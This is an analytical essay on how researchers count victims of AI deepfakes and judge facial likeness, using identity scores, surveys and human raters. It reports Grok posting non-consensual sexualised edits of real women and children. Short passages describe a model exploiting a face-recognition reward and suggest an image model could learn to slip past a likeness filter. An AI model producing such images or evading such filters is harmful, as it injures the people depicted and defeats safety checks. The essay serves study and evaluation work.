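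The researchers call their 22.7% estimate for private individuals conservative because the model may have put some of them in other categories. But it could also have labelled some content creators as private individuals. The model mostly confused private individuals, content creators and "other", which together make up 65% of the entries, so the true share of private individuals could be far from 22.7% in either direction. A much better estimate would require searching the web for each person.

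Fontana and colleagues also lost 1,436 conversations, almost 3%, because the images were no longer available. This loss is unlikely to be random, since a victim who complains successfully, or deletes her own photo in alarm, removes her case from the sample. X had declined the team's request for official research access, so they collected the conversations through accounts set up for the purpose. X could trace nearly every picture to its source, including the deleted ones.

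### Asking the people depicted

All of these audits count images or conversations rather than people, and one person may appear in hundreds of the 3 million images. To count victims, an auditor would have to group the images by person. Raters who don't know the people pictured tend to mistake photos of one person for photos of different people, as the British students did in the card-sorting experiment. An audit that relied on such raters could count one victim as several.

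Surveys avoid this problem by asking people whether they have been deepfaked. The respondents act as the raters, and nobody knows their faces better. They also know whether they posed for a picture, so they can often tell it is fake when a stranger could not.

The largest recent surveys of deepfake victims covered children. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reported on household surveys in 11 countries, with about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each. It estimated that, within a single year, people had made sexually explicit deepfakes of at least 1.2 million children. The rate was as high as one child in 25 in some of the countries. UNICEF and its partners calculated the total by applying each country's rate to its population of children who use the internet.

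In September, UNICEF Innocenti published a fuller report, *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), which gives a figure of over 1.1 million children in nine countries, based on about 9,000 interviews from the same research project. The total is presumably lower because the report covers fewer countries, not because of a decline. The surveys ended in early 2025, according to UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), so both figures predate the Grok episode.

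In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. They found that 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse, but this includes real intimate photos that someone took, shared or threatened to share without consent. For deepfakes alone, they cite an earlier survey in which 1.2% of respondents said someone had made sexual deepfakes of them.

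Respondents make errors too. Most obviously, they can't report a picture they have never heard of. How often this happens must depend on where the picture appears. Grok posted its edits as public replies, often under the victim's own photo, and some women saw them and demanded their removal. But Cui and colleagues found that pictures of non-celebrities on 4chan rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so the people in them may never find out.

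Victims who know about a deepfake of themselves may not want to tell an interviewer. In UNICEF's surveys, children had told nobody about more than 40% of cases of online sexual abuse of all kinds, and had reported fewer than 1% to the police, a social worker or a helpline. Of the victims Umbach and colleagues surveyed, 30.9% had told no one. These victims disclosed the abuse in the surveys, but others presumably did not. UNICEF says in *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) that the true scale of abuse is likely far higher than its estimates.

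Other errors push the figure up. A child may know a picture of her is fake without knowing how someone made it. A young woman from Montenegro told UNICEF's interviewers that she opened a message from a fake profile and found her own head on another person's body. She recognized herself at once, but neither she nor anyone else could easily tell whether the sender had used AI or ordinary photo-editing software. In the countries where the fewest children had used AI, a substantial number didn't know what AI was.

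The Rogan-Gladen correction also works for surveys. In a country where 4% of 1,000 children say yes, the estimate rests on about 40 answers. If only half of the real victims know about the pictures and admit it, and 1% of the other children say yes by mistake, the true rate would be about 6%. If 3% of the others said yes by mistake, it would be about 2%. The 1.2% figure for adults is even more sensitive to mistaken answers, because a false-positive rate of 1% would account for most of it. UNICEF is probably right that victims' silence causes more error than mistaken yes answers, but nobody has measured either error for deepfakes.

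Researchers also define the abuse differently. In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) include images altered without AI and threats to create or share a fake, so a person can be a victim when no picture exists. The scoping review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* found little research on how common deepfake abuse is, partly because studies often group it with other kinds of image-based abuse. Such choices can matter a lot. Umbach and colleagues report that across earlier studies of one older form of abuse, sharing intimate images without consent, the share of people affected ranged from 1.1% to 28.5%. The studies used different samples and worded their questions differently, with some asking about "posting" and others "sending", or about "nude" images and others "sexual" ones.

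Reports to a helpline or removal service also come from the person depicted. In Britain, children can use Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives 420 reports of images that children believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The doubling in pace may reflect more abuse, more children knowing about the service, or both. The count is far below the number of children affected because it includes only those who discovered an image and asked for help.

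### Who goes uncounted

| Method | People it tends to miss | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting sexualised images | Nobody in particular, but it cannot separate real people from invented ones | Consensual edits and invented people |
| Recognising public figures | People famous only locally | Lookalikes of celebrities |
| Tracing source photos | People whose photos or posts have disappeared, and those targeted in private | Source photos that are themselves fake |
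| Victim surveys | People who never find out or don't tell | Threats and edits made without AI |
| Removal requests | Everyone who doesn't ask for help | Real images that the person believes are fake |

Private individuals are the easiest to miss, since hardly any panel or model can identify them. Cui and colleagues add that celebrity cases stand out because they are concentrated. The ten most targeted celebrities accounted for 16% of celebrity content on the board, and pictures of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads. A private person may appear in only one thread, so researchers who sample the most visible websites will mostly find celebrities. Some sites also allow only celebrity targets, which helps explain why earlier studies found so few private people.

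Bouchaud's method has the opposite bias. Anyone the model doesn't recognise counts as a regular user, even a regional politician or a minor streamer. These errors make private victims seem more common and hide the locally famous. The Center did identify Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in one image, but a list of names doesn't show how many similar politicians it missed. Fontana and colleagues found that 84.9% of the names their model proposed were correct, but this figure doesn't measure how many public figures the model failed to name. The annotators also saw each proposed name before judging it, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

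Surveys count private people and celebrities in the same way, but a sample of 1,000 is unlikely to include any celebrities, and it would count each one once even if there were thousands of pictures of them. Surveys therefore provide little information about the abuse of famous women. UNICEF's surveys also leave out children under 12 and those who don't use the internet, although someone else can post a photo of a child who has never been online.

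The Grok counts from X all exclude what people made in private. X's January restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where, according to Conger and colleagues, users could still generate sexual content. A private edit has no public reply chain to trace, and the victim is less likely to hear of it.

Researchers who trace source photos could measure how many victims a survey would miss by writing to a random sample of people whose photos Grok had altered and asking whether they already knew. The share who did would be an upper limit on the share of victims a survey could find, since some who know would not tell an interviewer. The researchers would need to have support ready for the others, who would be learning of the abuse from them.

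## Can face-recognition software or AI models replace the raters?

Software would solve several of the raters' problems. It returns the same number for the same two pictures every time, no matter how many it has already compared, and it can check a sexual image without another person seeing it. But someone still has to decide what the number means before it can be used as a label.

### From two faces to a yes or no

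Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, describe the usual steps. One program finds each face in a picture and crops it. A second program, a recogniser called ArcFace, converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like the direction of an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Developers train recognisers so that different photos of one person give arrows pointing in similar directions. The identity score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

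s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The arrows for (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The score is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

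Cheng and colleagues took one real photo of each of 240 people and scored its similarity to 24 other photos of the same person. The average score was 0.677 with ArcFace, 0.656 with a recogniser called AdaFace and 0.736 with FaceNet. Photos of somebody else scored about 0.01 with all three. A score of 0.7 is therefore above the average for a real photo with ArcFace or AdaFace, but below the average with FaceNet.

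For generated faces, whoever runs the test usually chooses the threshold that turns the score into a yes or no. In the earlier version of their study of how image models learn faces, Verma and colleagues compared celebrity photos from the web. The lowest similarity between photos of the same person was 0.56 and the highest between photos of different people was 0.36, so they set the threshold halfway between, at 0.46, and it made no errors on those photos. But they had used software to pick the most mutually similar group from a hundred search results for each celebrity, then checked that group by hand. Photos in which a celebrity looked different from usual were unlikely to be included, so the threshold would probably make more errors on ordinary photos.

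Borse and colleagues count two faces as the same person at 0.5. If the man in handcuffs scored 0.48 against the actor's photo, he would count as the actor under only one of the two teams' thresholds. The teams may also have used different versions of the recogniser, so even equal thresholds could mean different things.

NIST's approach of fixing the false-match rate and deriving the threshold from it is more principled. But that threshold is calibrated on photographs of real people, and generated likenesses tend to score lower. Verma and colleagues treat an average score of 0.26 as high for a model's pictures of the actor Thandiwe Newton, even though a photo of her with that score would fall below their own threshold of 0.46. An evaluator who applied the photographic threshold to generated pictures like these would classify most of them as showing no particular person.

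Ren and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold by reporting the share of pictures that pass at each threshold in a range. At lenient thresholds, the image systems they tested hardly differed, because most pictures from every system passed. Above about 0.6, systems built on a product from the researchers' own company had many more pictures pass than the others did. Strict thresholds matter to a customer who wants a perfect portrait, but lenient ones are probably more relevant to a safety test, since an imperfect likeness can still harm someone.

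Scores also depend on how researchers combine several reference photos. Cheng and colleagues score a picture against each photo and average the results, while Ren and colleagues average the photos' embeddings first and score the picture against that average, which they call an anchor. The two methods sound interchangeable, but when every embedding has length 1 they are related by

average of the scores = score against the anchor × length of the averaged embedding

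The averaged embedding is shorter than 1 because the photos' embeddings point in slightly different directions. For 24 photos with a typical similarity of 0.677, its length is √(1/24 + 23/24 × 0.677) ≈ 0.83. A picture that scores 0.60 by the first method would score about 0.72 by the second. An evaluator who copies a threshold from one paper and a scoring method from another could turn many failures into passes.

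### Fifteen people and forty celebrities

The most encouraging comparison between identity scores and human judgment comes from the final version of the same study. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many photos of a person an image model needs in its training data before it can imitate that person. For each of 400 celebrities, they estimated the number of training photos and had the model draw 1,000 pictures, which they scored against those photos. They called the number of photos at which the scores jumped the "imitation threshold". For celebrities and one early version of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, it was about 400 photos. Across all the models, including a parallel test with artists' styles, it ranged from about 200 to 700.

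To check the identity scores, the researchers asked 15 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how similar 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities were to real photos. Half of the celebrities had fewer training photos than the imitation threshold and half had more. The ratings and the identity scores had a rank correlation of 0.85.

A correlation of 0.85 is strong, but the choice of celebrities made it easier to achieve. Below the imitation threshold, the model mostly drew people who looked nothing like the celebrity, and the scores were close to zero. Suppose the software and the raters both ranked every picture from the lower half below every picture from the upper half, but their rankings within each half were unrelated. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.75. So most of the 0.85 could come from telling obvious failures from reasonable likenesses, whereas an evaluator needs help with the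 cases in between, such as the man in handcuffs.

Verma and colleagues also checked whether people would put the imitation threshold in the same place. They counted a rating of 3 or more as a successful imitation, treated the result as ground truth, and compared it with whether the celebrity had more training photos than the threshold. The two agreed 82.5% of the time. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the identity score, because the comparison is between ratings and numbers of training photos.

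The figure corresponds to agreement on 33 of the 40 celebrities. Half of the celebrities were above the threshold by design, so chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is about 0.65. With only 40 celebrities, the margin of error runs from roughly 68% to 91%.

The result also depends on setting the cut at 3, the middle of the scale, which counts every picture that a rater was undecided about as a success. If five of the celebrities with many training photos had ratings between 3 and 4, moving the cut to 4 would turn them into failures and lower the agreement from 33 celebrities to 28, or 70%. If five of the seven disagreements were instead celebrities with few training photos and ratings just above 3, the stricter cut would raise the agreement to 38, or 95%. People also use such scales differently, so one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 4. Verma and colleagues adjusted each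 person's ratings for this before calculating the correlation, but a fixed cut at 3 brings the problem back.

The result could also depend on whether the 15 raters knew the celebrities, and the body of the paper doesn't include that information. The full list runs from people with no photos in the training data to Johnny Depp, with about 90,000, and Donald Trump, with about 360,000. Raters are more likely to know the more famous faces. In the likeness experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, better-known celebrities received higher ratings from people who knew them, so some of the 15 may also have rated famous people more generously. Fame would then raise both the ratings and the number of training photos, making the two agree more than the quality of the pictures justified. Raters who had never heard of any of the celebrities might have produced a lower figure from the same pictures.

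### A score higher than a real photograph

Cheng and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with MYSTIQUE, their face-swapping method for film and television. InSwapper scored 0.715, higher than even a real photo of the target (the person whose face the software inserts), but it lost to MYSTIQUE on likeness in 98% of trials.

InSwapper's pictures could score higher than a real photo of the woman without the face-recognition software being wrong, because by its measure they were unusually typical pictures of her. Any single photo has its own lighting, pose and expression, which pull its embedding away from those of her other photos. The researchers gave InSwapper the average of 24 embeddings, in which many of these differences cancel out. A picture that reproduced this average perfectly would score about 0.8 against new photos of her, compared with 0.677 for a typical real photo. When the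 researchers gave programs of this kind only one photo, their scores fell by 0.06 to 0.11, and a drop of that size would put InSwapper below the real photo.

The software was still misleading about the shape of the face. The researchers rendered 29 computer-made characters, so they could also render the target with the same pose, expression and lighting as the picture being altered, and use that as the correct answer. InSwapper's jawlines were on average 0.116 away from the correct ones, in units of half the distance between the eyes. Leaving the original face untouched would have given 0.128, so InSwapper had hardly moved the jaw towards the target. MYSTIQUE reduced the distance to 0.083, so the raters had good reason to prefer it.

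But some raters may simply have been choosing the sharper picture, since MYSTIQUE generates faces at 256 pixels across and InSwapper at 128. In each trial, a rater saw the original photo of the target and two unlabelled results, then clicked on the result that looked more like the target and the one that looked more realistic. Against InSwapper, MYSTIQUE won on realism in 98% of the trials as well.

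Over all the trials, which included 14 competing systems, raters gave the same answer to both questions 87% of the time. When they found MYSTIQUE's picture more realistic, they also chose it as the better likeness in 95% of trials, compared with 43% when they found the other picture more realistic. Realism may have influenced their judgment of likeness, or likeness may have influenced their judgment of realism, since a swap with the wrong jaw may look less natural. The raters did sometimes separate the two. They found pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst more realistic than MYSTIQUE's in 85% of trials but closer to the target in only 63%.

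Raters agreed with one another less than the 98% suggests. When two of them judged the same trial, they chose the same likeness 82% of the time. Most answers favoured MYSTIQUE, so two people clicking at random in those proportions would have agreed 72.6% of the time:

κ = (0.820 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726) ≈ 0.34

This low kappa covers all 14 comparisons and probably reflects the close ones. It does not cast doubt on the finding that people preferred MYSTIQUE to InSwapper, but it is a reason not to rely on one rater when two results are similar.

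The researchers were also testing their own product. They built both sets of test pictures, and one of their own results appeared in every trial, so raters could have learned to recognise its style. But they took sensible precautions. They alternated the sides the results appeared on, scored identity with a face-recognition model they had not used in training, and published the comparison they lost to OpenAI's model.

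So the identity score was wrong about the jaw, and the 98% probably exaggerates the difference in likeness. Neither number measures whether a fake is recognisable enough to do harm, which is what matters for a safety test. Raters chose the better of two pictures, and the worse one may still have been perfectly recognisable, so InSwapper could lose 98% of its trials and still produce a damaging fake of the target every time.

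### What can distort an identity score

Other results from the same researchers show more directly how little the score responds to face shape. They trained one version of MYSTIQUE without the techniques meant to keep the original person's features out of the result. Its jawlines followed those of the original person with a strength of 0.82, where 0 means not at all and 1 means copied. With those techniques, the figure fell to 0.33, but the identity score barely changed, rising from 0.599 to 0.616. The comparison is indirect because the score came from real photos and the jawlines from rendered characters. Still, an evaluator looking only at the score would have thought the two versions almost equally good.

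Developers train face recognisers to give the same answer for sharp and blurred photos, which can make the programs insensitive to fine detail. In *Meta-LoRA*, Topal, Budak and colleagues (2025) found that one popular method for generating images of a given person tended to smooth out distinctive features, and they suspect that ordinary identity scores miss this. A scar or an unusual mole may be what a victim's friends would notice, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act mentions a unique birthmark as a way to identify someone.

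A score can also be too high because the picture copies the reference photo. Topal and colleagues observed that some image systems reproduce the pose and gaze of the photo they receive. Researchers often score the output against that same photo, and the copying raises the score because recognisers are sensitive to pose and gaze. Topal and colleagues therefore exclude that photo and average the scores against other photos of the same person. This improvement is easy to make, but it may not remove the whole effect. In their test set, each person wears the same clothes in front of the same background in every photo, so the remaining photos probably show the same lighting, hairstyle and age as the excluded one.

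Comparing against only the most similar photos can also be reasonable. Verma and colleagues scored each celebrity's generated pictures against only the ten most similar training photos. Their image model always generated Samuel L. Jackson as bald and middle-aged, with little or no beard, and they didn't want to penalise it for not reproducing his other looks. This makes sense for a safety test, because a picture that resembles him at one age is still a picture of him. But using only the most similar photos raises every score, including the scores for pictures of strangers, so the threshold has to rise too.

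A more serious problem arises when developers use the same recogniser to train a system and to test it. Borse and colleagues wanted image models to stop giving everyone in a group picture the same face. During training, they rewarded a model for making faces that ArcFace scored as dissimilar. They then used ArcFace to measure success, as the share of pictures in which no two faces scored 0.5 or more for similarity. That share rose from 48.2% to 98.6%. For image quality, they tested with an older version of the scoring program than the one used in training, to keep the comparison fair, but they took no such precaution in their main measure of identity.

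The faces probably did become more varied, but some of the gain may come from differences that affect ArcFace's output but not people's judgments. When the researchers rewarded variety alone, the model also learned to draw fewer people and to arrange faces in unnatural grids, so it was able to exploit a reward. A developer who trained an image model to stay below a likeness filter's threshold could have the same problem. The model might learn to draw faces that the filter's recogniser no longer matches to the actor, even though his fans still recognise him. Testing with a different recogniser would catch some of these pictures, but not those that exploit a weakness that both recognisers share.

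Scores usually fall when the face is small. In tests by Ren and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged about 0.71 for large faces and 0.56 for faces less than a tenth of the picture's height. GPT-Image-2 seems to draw small faces less accurately. Small faces also give the recogniser less detail, which could lower scores, but it can evidently handle them, since pictures made with the company's own identity system scored about 0.8 at every size. Averaging the scores for portraits and crowd scenes would hide this difference.

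### Scores learned from human judgments

Face-recognition software judges whether two photos show the same person, which is not quite the same as judging how alike two faces look. Training pushes the embeddings of different people apart even when a human observer would confuse their faces. Some researchers therefore train software on human similarity judgments instead. Cheng and colleagues cite two examples: PerFace (2025), which its developers intended for anonymising faces, and AlignFace (2026), which also relates the similarity to concepts people can interpret.

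Training the software on raters' answers should bring its scores closer to theirs, but it will also learn their mistakes. If strangers accept certain lookalikes as the actor, the software will learn to accept them too, and an evaluator who then tests it against a new panel of strangers will find excellent agreement. The training does remove some of the random disagreement, because one careless answer among thousands has little effect. Errors that most raters make, such as mistaking a change of camera distance for a change of face, will remain.

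The program may also learn something other than likeness. The MYSTIQUE raters' answers about likeness and realism coincided in 87% of trials, so a program trained on their likeness answers could match 87% of them by predicting which picture looked more realistic, without comparing either one with the target. To find out whether it had learned likeness, an evaluator would need trials in which the better likeness is the less realistic picture, such as a blurred photo of the right woman beside a sharp photo of her sister.

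The circularity does no harm if the raters' answers are what the evaluator wants to predict. Suppose she defines likeness as recognition by people who know the person. She can't show a sexual fake to the victim's friends, but she could show harmless generated portraits of volunteers to the volunteers' friends and ask whether they recognise the person. A program trained on those answers could then estimate whether friends would recognise the face in the sexual image. She would have to test the program on volunteers whose faces weren't used in training, and assume that people recognise faces as well in sexual images as in harmless portraits. Training it on answers from contractors who have never met the volunteers would be much cheaper, but the program would then predict contractors' judgments instead of friends'.

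### AI models as raters

An evaluator can ask a multimodal AI model, which accepts pictures as well as text, the same question in ordinary language that they would ask a contractor, so these models seem like the natural replacement. Researchers already use them to judge many other things about a picture. Ren and colleagues had one model score how well a picture followed its instructions and another score its visual quality, both from 0 to 10. But they explicitly excluded identity from the quality score, and measured it with face-recognition software and with people who knew the person. Cheng and colleagues used a multimodal model to sort faces by ethnicity when pairing people for their test, but used face-recognition software and human raters to judge likeness.

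The evidence on how well AI models name faces comes mainly from the deepfake audits, which didn't measure how many public figures the models failed to name. Those results also don't apply to a matching task, in which the model compares an output with a reference photo.

An evaluator would therefore have to measure a model's accuracy on pairs of photos with known answers before using it. Those pairs should include people the model has never encountered. A naming task favours famous people, because a model can only name somebody whose face and name it has learned. A model shouldn't need that knowledge to match a face to a reference photo, but if given two pictures of George Clooney, it might recognise him in each without comparing them. Its accuracy on celebrities would then be a poor guide to how well it could match two pictures of a private person.

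The model's answer may not be based on the face. If the evaluator includes the user's prompt, the model's input contains the actor's name, and it can answer "yes" because a picture made for that prompt ought to show him. A headline, a caption or a name on a jersey could also give away the identity. Cropping the picture to the face and leaving out the prompt would test the face alone, though the model would then have less information than a real audience does. Running the test both ways would be worthwhile, because the difference shows how much of the identification depends on context.

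A model may also refuse to identify a person from a face, and the evaluator then has to decide how to count the refusal. Suppose 100 pictures show the requested people and the model could identify 80 of them, but it refuses to answer for 30 of those 80. If refusals count as "not recognised", the model's sensitivity is 50%. If the evaluator excludes them, it is 50 of 70, or 71%. Both figures are below the 80% the model is capable of, and a new privacy rule from the developer could change both without any change in the model's ability. Refusals may also be more common for some kinds of people or pictures, which could distort comparisons between groups. Evaluators should at least report refusals separately.

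Using a developer's model to grade pictures from the same developer also creates a conflict of interest. Borse and colleagues marked some of Google's results as possibly misleading because a Gemini model had judged pictures made by another Gemini model. They were scoring whether people in the pictures performed the requested actions, but the problem is at least as serious for judgments of identity. A grader and a likeness filter trained on similar data will probably recognize the same famous faces and miss the same obscure ones, which would make the filter look better than it is. A grader from another company would help, although models trained on the same public internet will have many of the same gaps.

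### People checking the software's matches

A common compromise is to let software quickly find possible matches and have a person make the final decision. For example, an auditor trying to identify a woman in an online picture could search a database of faces and look through the closest results. This method can be much less accurate than the software's test results suggest.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people could find a person among the matches suggested by face-recognition software. They used software that the Australian Passport Office used to look for fraud. In an official benchmark with 1.6 million police photos, it had put the right person among its top eight results about 90% of the time. The researchers used it to search more than a million passport photos, then showed participants each applicant's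 photo above eight candidates. In half of the lists, they had replaced the least similar candidate with an older passport photo of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

In the first experiment, 36 students got 45% of the lists right when the applicant was an adult, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children, although they could take as long as they liked. The second experiment set a limit of 18 seconds per list and included people who did this for a living:

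| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff checked about 60 lists a day at work and did no better than the untrained group. Individual passport officers' scores, including the examiners', ranged from 20% to 85%, and years of service made no difference. The specialists did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say she wasn't.

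Ageing caused part of the difficulty, since the two photos of an adult applicant were taken almost ten years apart on average. But people also made many mistakes when the applicant was absent, which ageing can't explain. White and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the large number of faces the software can search. From a million people, it can find eight who look remarkably like the applicant, whereas a psychologist choosing from a small collection has to settle for weaker lookalikes. A better search program with a larger database could therefore make the person's part of the job harder.

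A deepfake auditor's identifications would probably be less reliable than these participants', because most private women will not be in whatever database she searches. Suppose she searches for 100 women, and the software returns a list of possible matches for each. Ten of the women are in the database and always appear on their own lists. If she judges 48% of the lists correctly, both when the right woman is listed and when she isn't, she will correctly identify about five women and name the wrong person for about 47 of the 90 who aren't in the database. Fewer than one in ten of her identifications would be correct. She could reduce the damage by treating the lists as leads and looking for other evidence, such as the original photo, before naming anyone.

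Reviewing the software's matches also corrects only false alarms. The researcher who checked the flagged Grok conversations for Fontana and colleagues could remove those, but could not identify a victim whose case the AI model had failed to flag. A lower threshold would send the reviewer more of the missed cases but also many more false ones, and someone working through a long list of mostly wrong faces may start to miss the right ones.

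## Can selection, training or pooling produce labels good enough to use?

An evaluator who needs better human labels can choose better raters, train them, pool their answers, or change the task. Pooling gives the largest improvement for the money when the raters do not know the face. Raters who know the face are better still, but they are hard to find.

### Choosing people who are good at it

Super-recognisers can be much better than average. Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, tested four members of a specialist team in London. The four averaged 95.8% on the short Glasgow test, against 81.3% for police trainees. On a harder test made from photos of male models, they averaged 90.3%, against 73.6% for students.

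Super-recognisers are rare. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, gave three online face tests to 1,600 employees of an Australian police force. Only 15, about one in 107, scored at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm on all three. A looser rule, which required only that the average of the three scores be that high, admitted 54. Members of both groups later looked for a person in a list of faces suggested by software, a task on which untrained people are right just under half the time. The strictly selected group got 73.4% right and the looser group 65.4%, and nobody got every answer right. At the strict rate, an evaluator would have to test more than 500 people to find five raters.

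Milder selection improves accuracy less. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, 114 students took several tests and then did a similar list task a week later. Those who averaged at least one standard deviation above the mean on the tests got 77.9% right, compared with 70.5% for everyone. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 20.8% to 13.1%. When true likenesses are rare, false alarms are the error an evaluator most needs to reduce. Some of the selected students still did worse than the average student.

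One test is not enough to choose raters, partly because the standard tests don't measure exactly the skill needed. Scores on the Glasgow test and on a face memory test correlated with scores on the later list task at only 0.46 and 0.41. Scores from an earlier session of the list task, which used different faces, correlated at 0.60. An evaluator should therefore test candidates on generated pictures like the ones they will label.

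Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021) point out in *When two fields collide* that researchers don't agree on who counts as a super-recogniser. Some studies use a single memory test, which can miss people who are excellent at comparing photos. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, compared three laboratory tests with five tests made from real police images. Of the 270 Berlin officers who took all eight, 68 met the laboratory criteria, and as a group they did better than the others on every police test. Some officers who missed the criteria also did extremely well. Ramon helped develop the police tests, so she has an interest in showing that laboratory tests fall short, but the data are public.

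### Super-recognisers and forensic examiners

Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for police and courts, reach similar accuracy in a different way. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave both groups 20 difficult face pairs from an international proficiency test. Participants rated each pair from −5 (strong support for different people) to 5 (strong support for the same person). The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

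| Who took the test | Number | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 106 | 76.2% |
| Face-recognition programs | 10 | 87.6% |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Forensic examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 19 | 97.4% |

The differences between the examiners, super-recognisers and programs were not statistically significant. But the examiners took an average of 8.7 hours over the 20 pairs, and the super-recognisers took 1.1 hours. On another test, super-recognisers were already accurate after seeing each pair for two seconds. Examiners did no better than students at two seconds and did better than them only when they had 30 seconds.

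Super-recognisers also leaned strongly towards "same person", while examiners had no clear bias. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident claims that two different people were the same, a mistake the examiners never made. Examiners answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time and super-recognisers 0.3%. Examiners also agree with one another more. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average kappa of 0.48 between pairs of examiners and 0.26 between pairs of super-recognisers, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

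A panel of super-recognisers might confidently mistake too many generic handsome men for the actor. Examiners would be safer, but at 26 minutes a pair, each would need about 435 hours to label 1,000 pictures. An evaluator could reasonably use super-recognisers for the first pass and examiners for the disputed cases.

### Are super-recognisers better with AI-generated faces?

Super-recognisers are somewhat better than ordinary viewers at noticing that a face is artificial. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people real faces and faces from StyleGAN3, an image generator released in 2021. Super-recognisers identified 41% of the artificial faces and ordinary viewers about 30%. Once the researchers allowed for response bias, super-recognisers performed at chance and ordinary viewers performed below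 it, because the ordinary viewers found the artificial faces more real than the real ones.

Work from 2026 reports similar findings. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which super-recognisers had a slight advantage, apparently because they noticed that generated faces look unusually average. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Australian National University, 2026) describes tests of 125 people, including 36 super-recognisers, and warns that most people overestimate their ability to spot a fake.

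None of these studies tested whether people could tell whose face a picture showed, so this advantage is useful mainly to someone auditing images found online. Super-recognisers are probably also better than average at matching a generated face to a photo, since they are much better with photographs, but how much better is unknown.

### What training achieves

Years on the job did not make passport officers more accurate, probably because they seldom learned which of their decisions were wrong. Short courses also have a poor record. Many teach people to compare faces feature by feature, as forensic examiners do, but telling people to do this is apparently not enough. Megreya (2018), in *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching*, gave that instruction to 20 students and found no improvement. Another 20, told to look at each face as a whole, became faster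 but clearly less accurate, especially with pairs of different people. With so few students, the study could have missed a small benefit from comparing features, but the harm from viewing faces as a whole was large. Evaluators shouldn't tell raters to trust their first impression.

Requiring people to compare faces feature by feature works better than recommending it. Megreya describes an experiment in which viewers rated the similarity of eleven features, such as the ears, jawline and scars, before deciding whether the faces matched. They accepted more of the true matches but became no better at rejecting false ones. A form like this could help raters recognise the actor in a poor likeness, but it would not solve the problem of false alarms.

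In *Unfamiliar face matching*, Gentry (2019) showed people example pairs labelled "same" or "different" while they worked. People with low initial scores improved, and they kept some of the improvement after the examples were removed, even with new faces. A later experiment that tracked eye movements found no clear benefit. Labelled examples cost almost nothing, so they are worth including, especially if they show how much bad drawing a rater should tolerate.

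Training to spot artificial faces has had more success. After about five minutes of instruction and feedback, super-recognisers in the study by Gray and colleagues identified 64% of the artificial faces, and ordinary viewers 51%. The trained participants were different people from the untrained ones. The lessons pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, which better generators no longer produce. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) makes the same criticism of training based on flaws. The university's researchers instead taught people about general differences, such as the tendency of AI faces to look less emotional. According to the University of Aberdeen's account of the same title, everyone improved and the best performers were nearly perfect.

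### Combining several people's answers

The best-known study of pooling, *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), also compares the largest range of experts. It used 20 pairs of frontal photos, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people, chosen because they had been especially hard for earlier viewers and older software. Participants rated each pair from −3 to +3. Students did the test in one sitting, while everyone else had up to three months and could use their own tools.

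To measure the effect of pooling, the researchers drew panels of up to ten people at random from a group, averaged each panel's ratings for each pair and calculated the AUC of the averages. They repeated this 100 times for each panel size.

| Group | People | Median AUC, working alone | Median AUC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.0 with four people |
| Facial reviewers, trained for quicker checks | 30 | 0.87 | 0.98 with ten |
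| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 1.0 with three |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.97 with ten |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 with ten |

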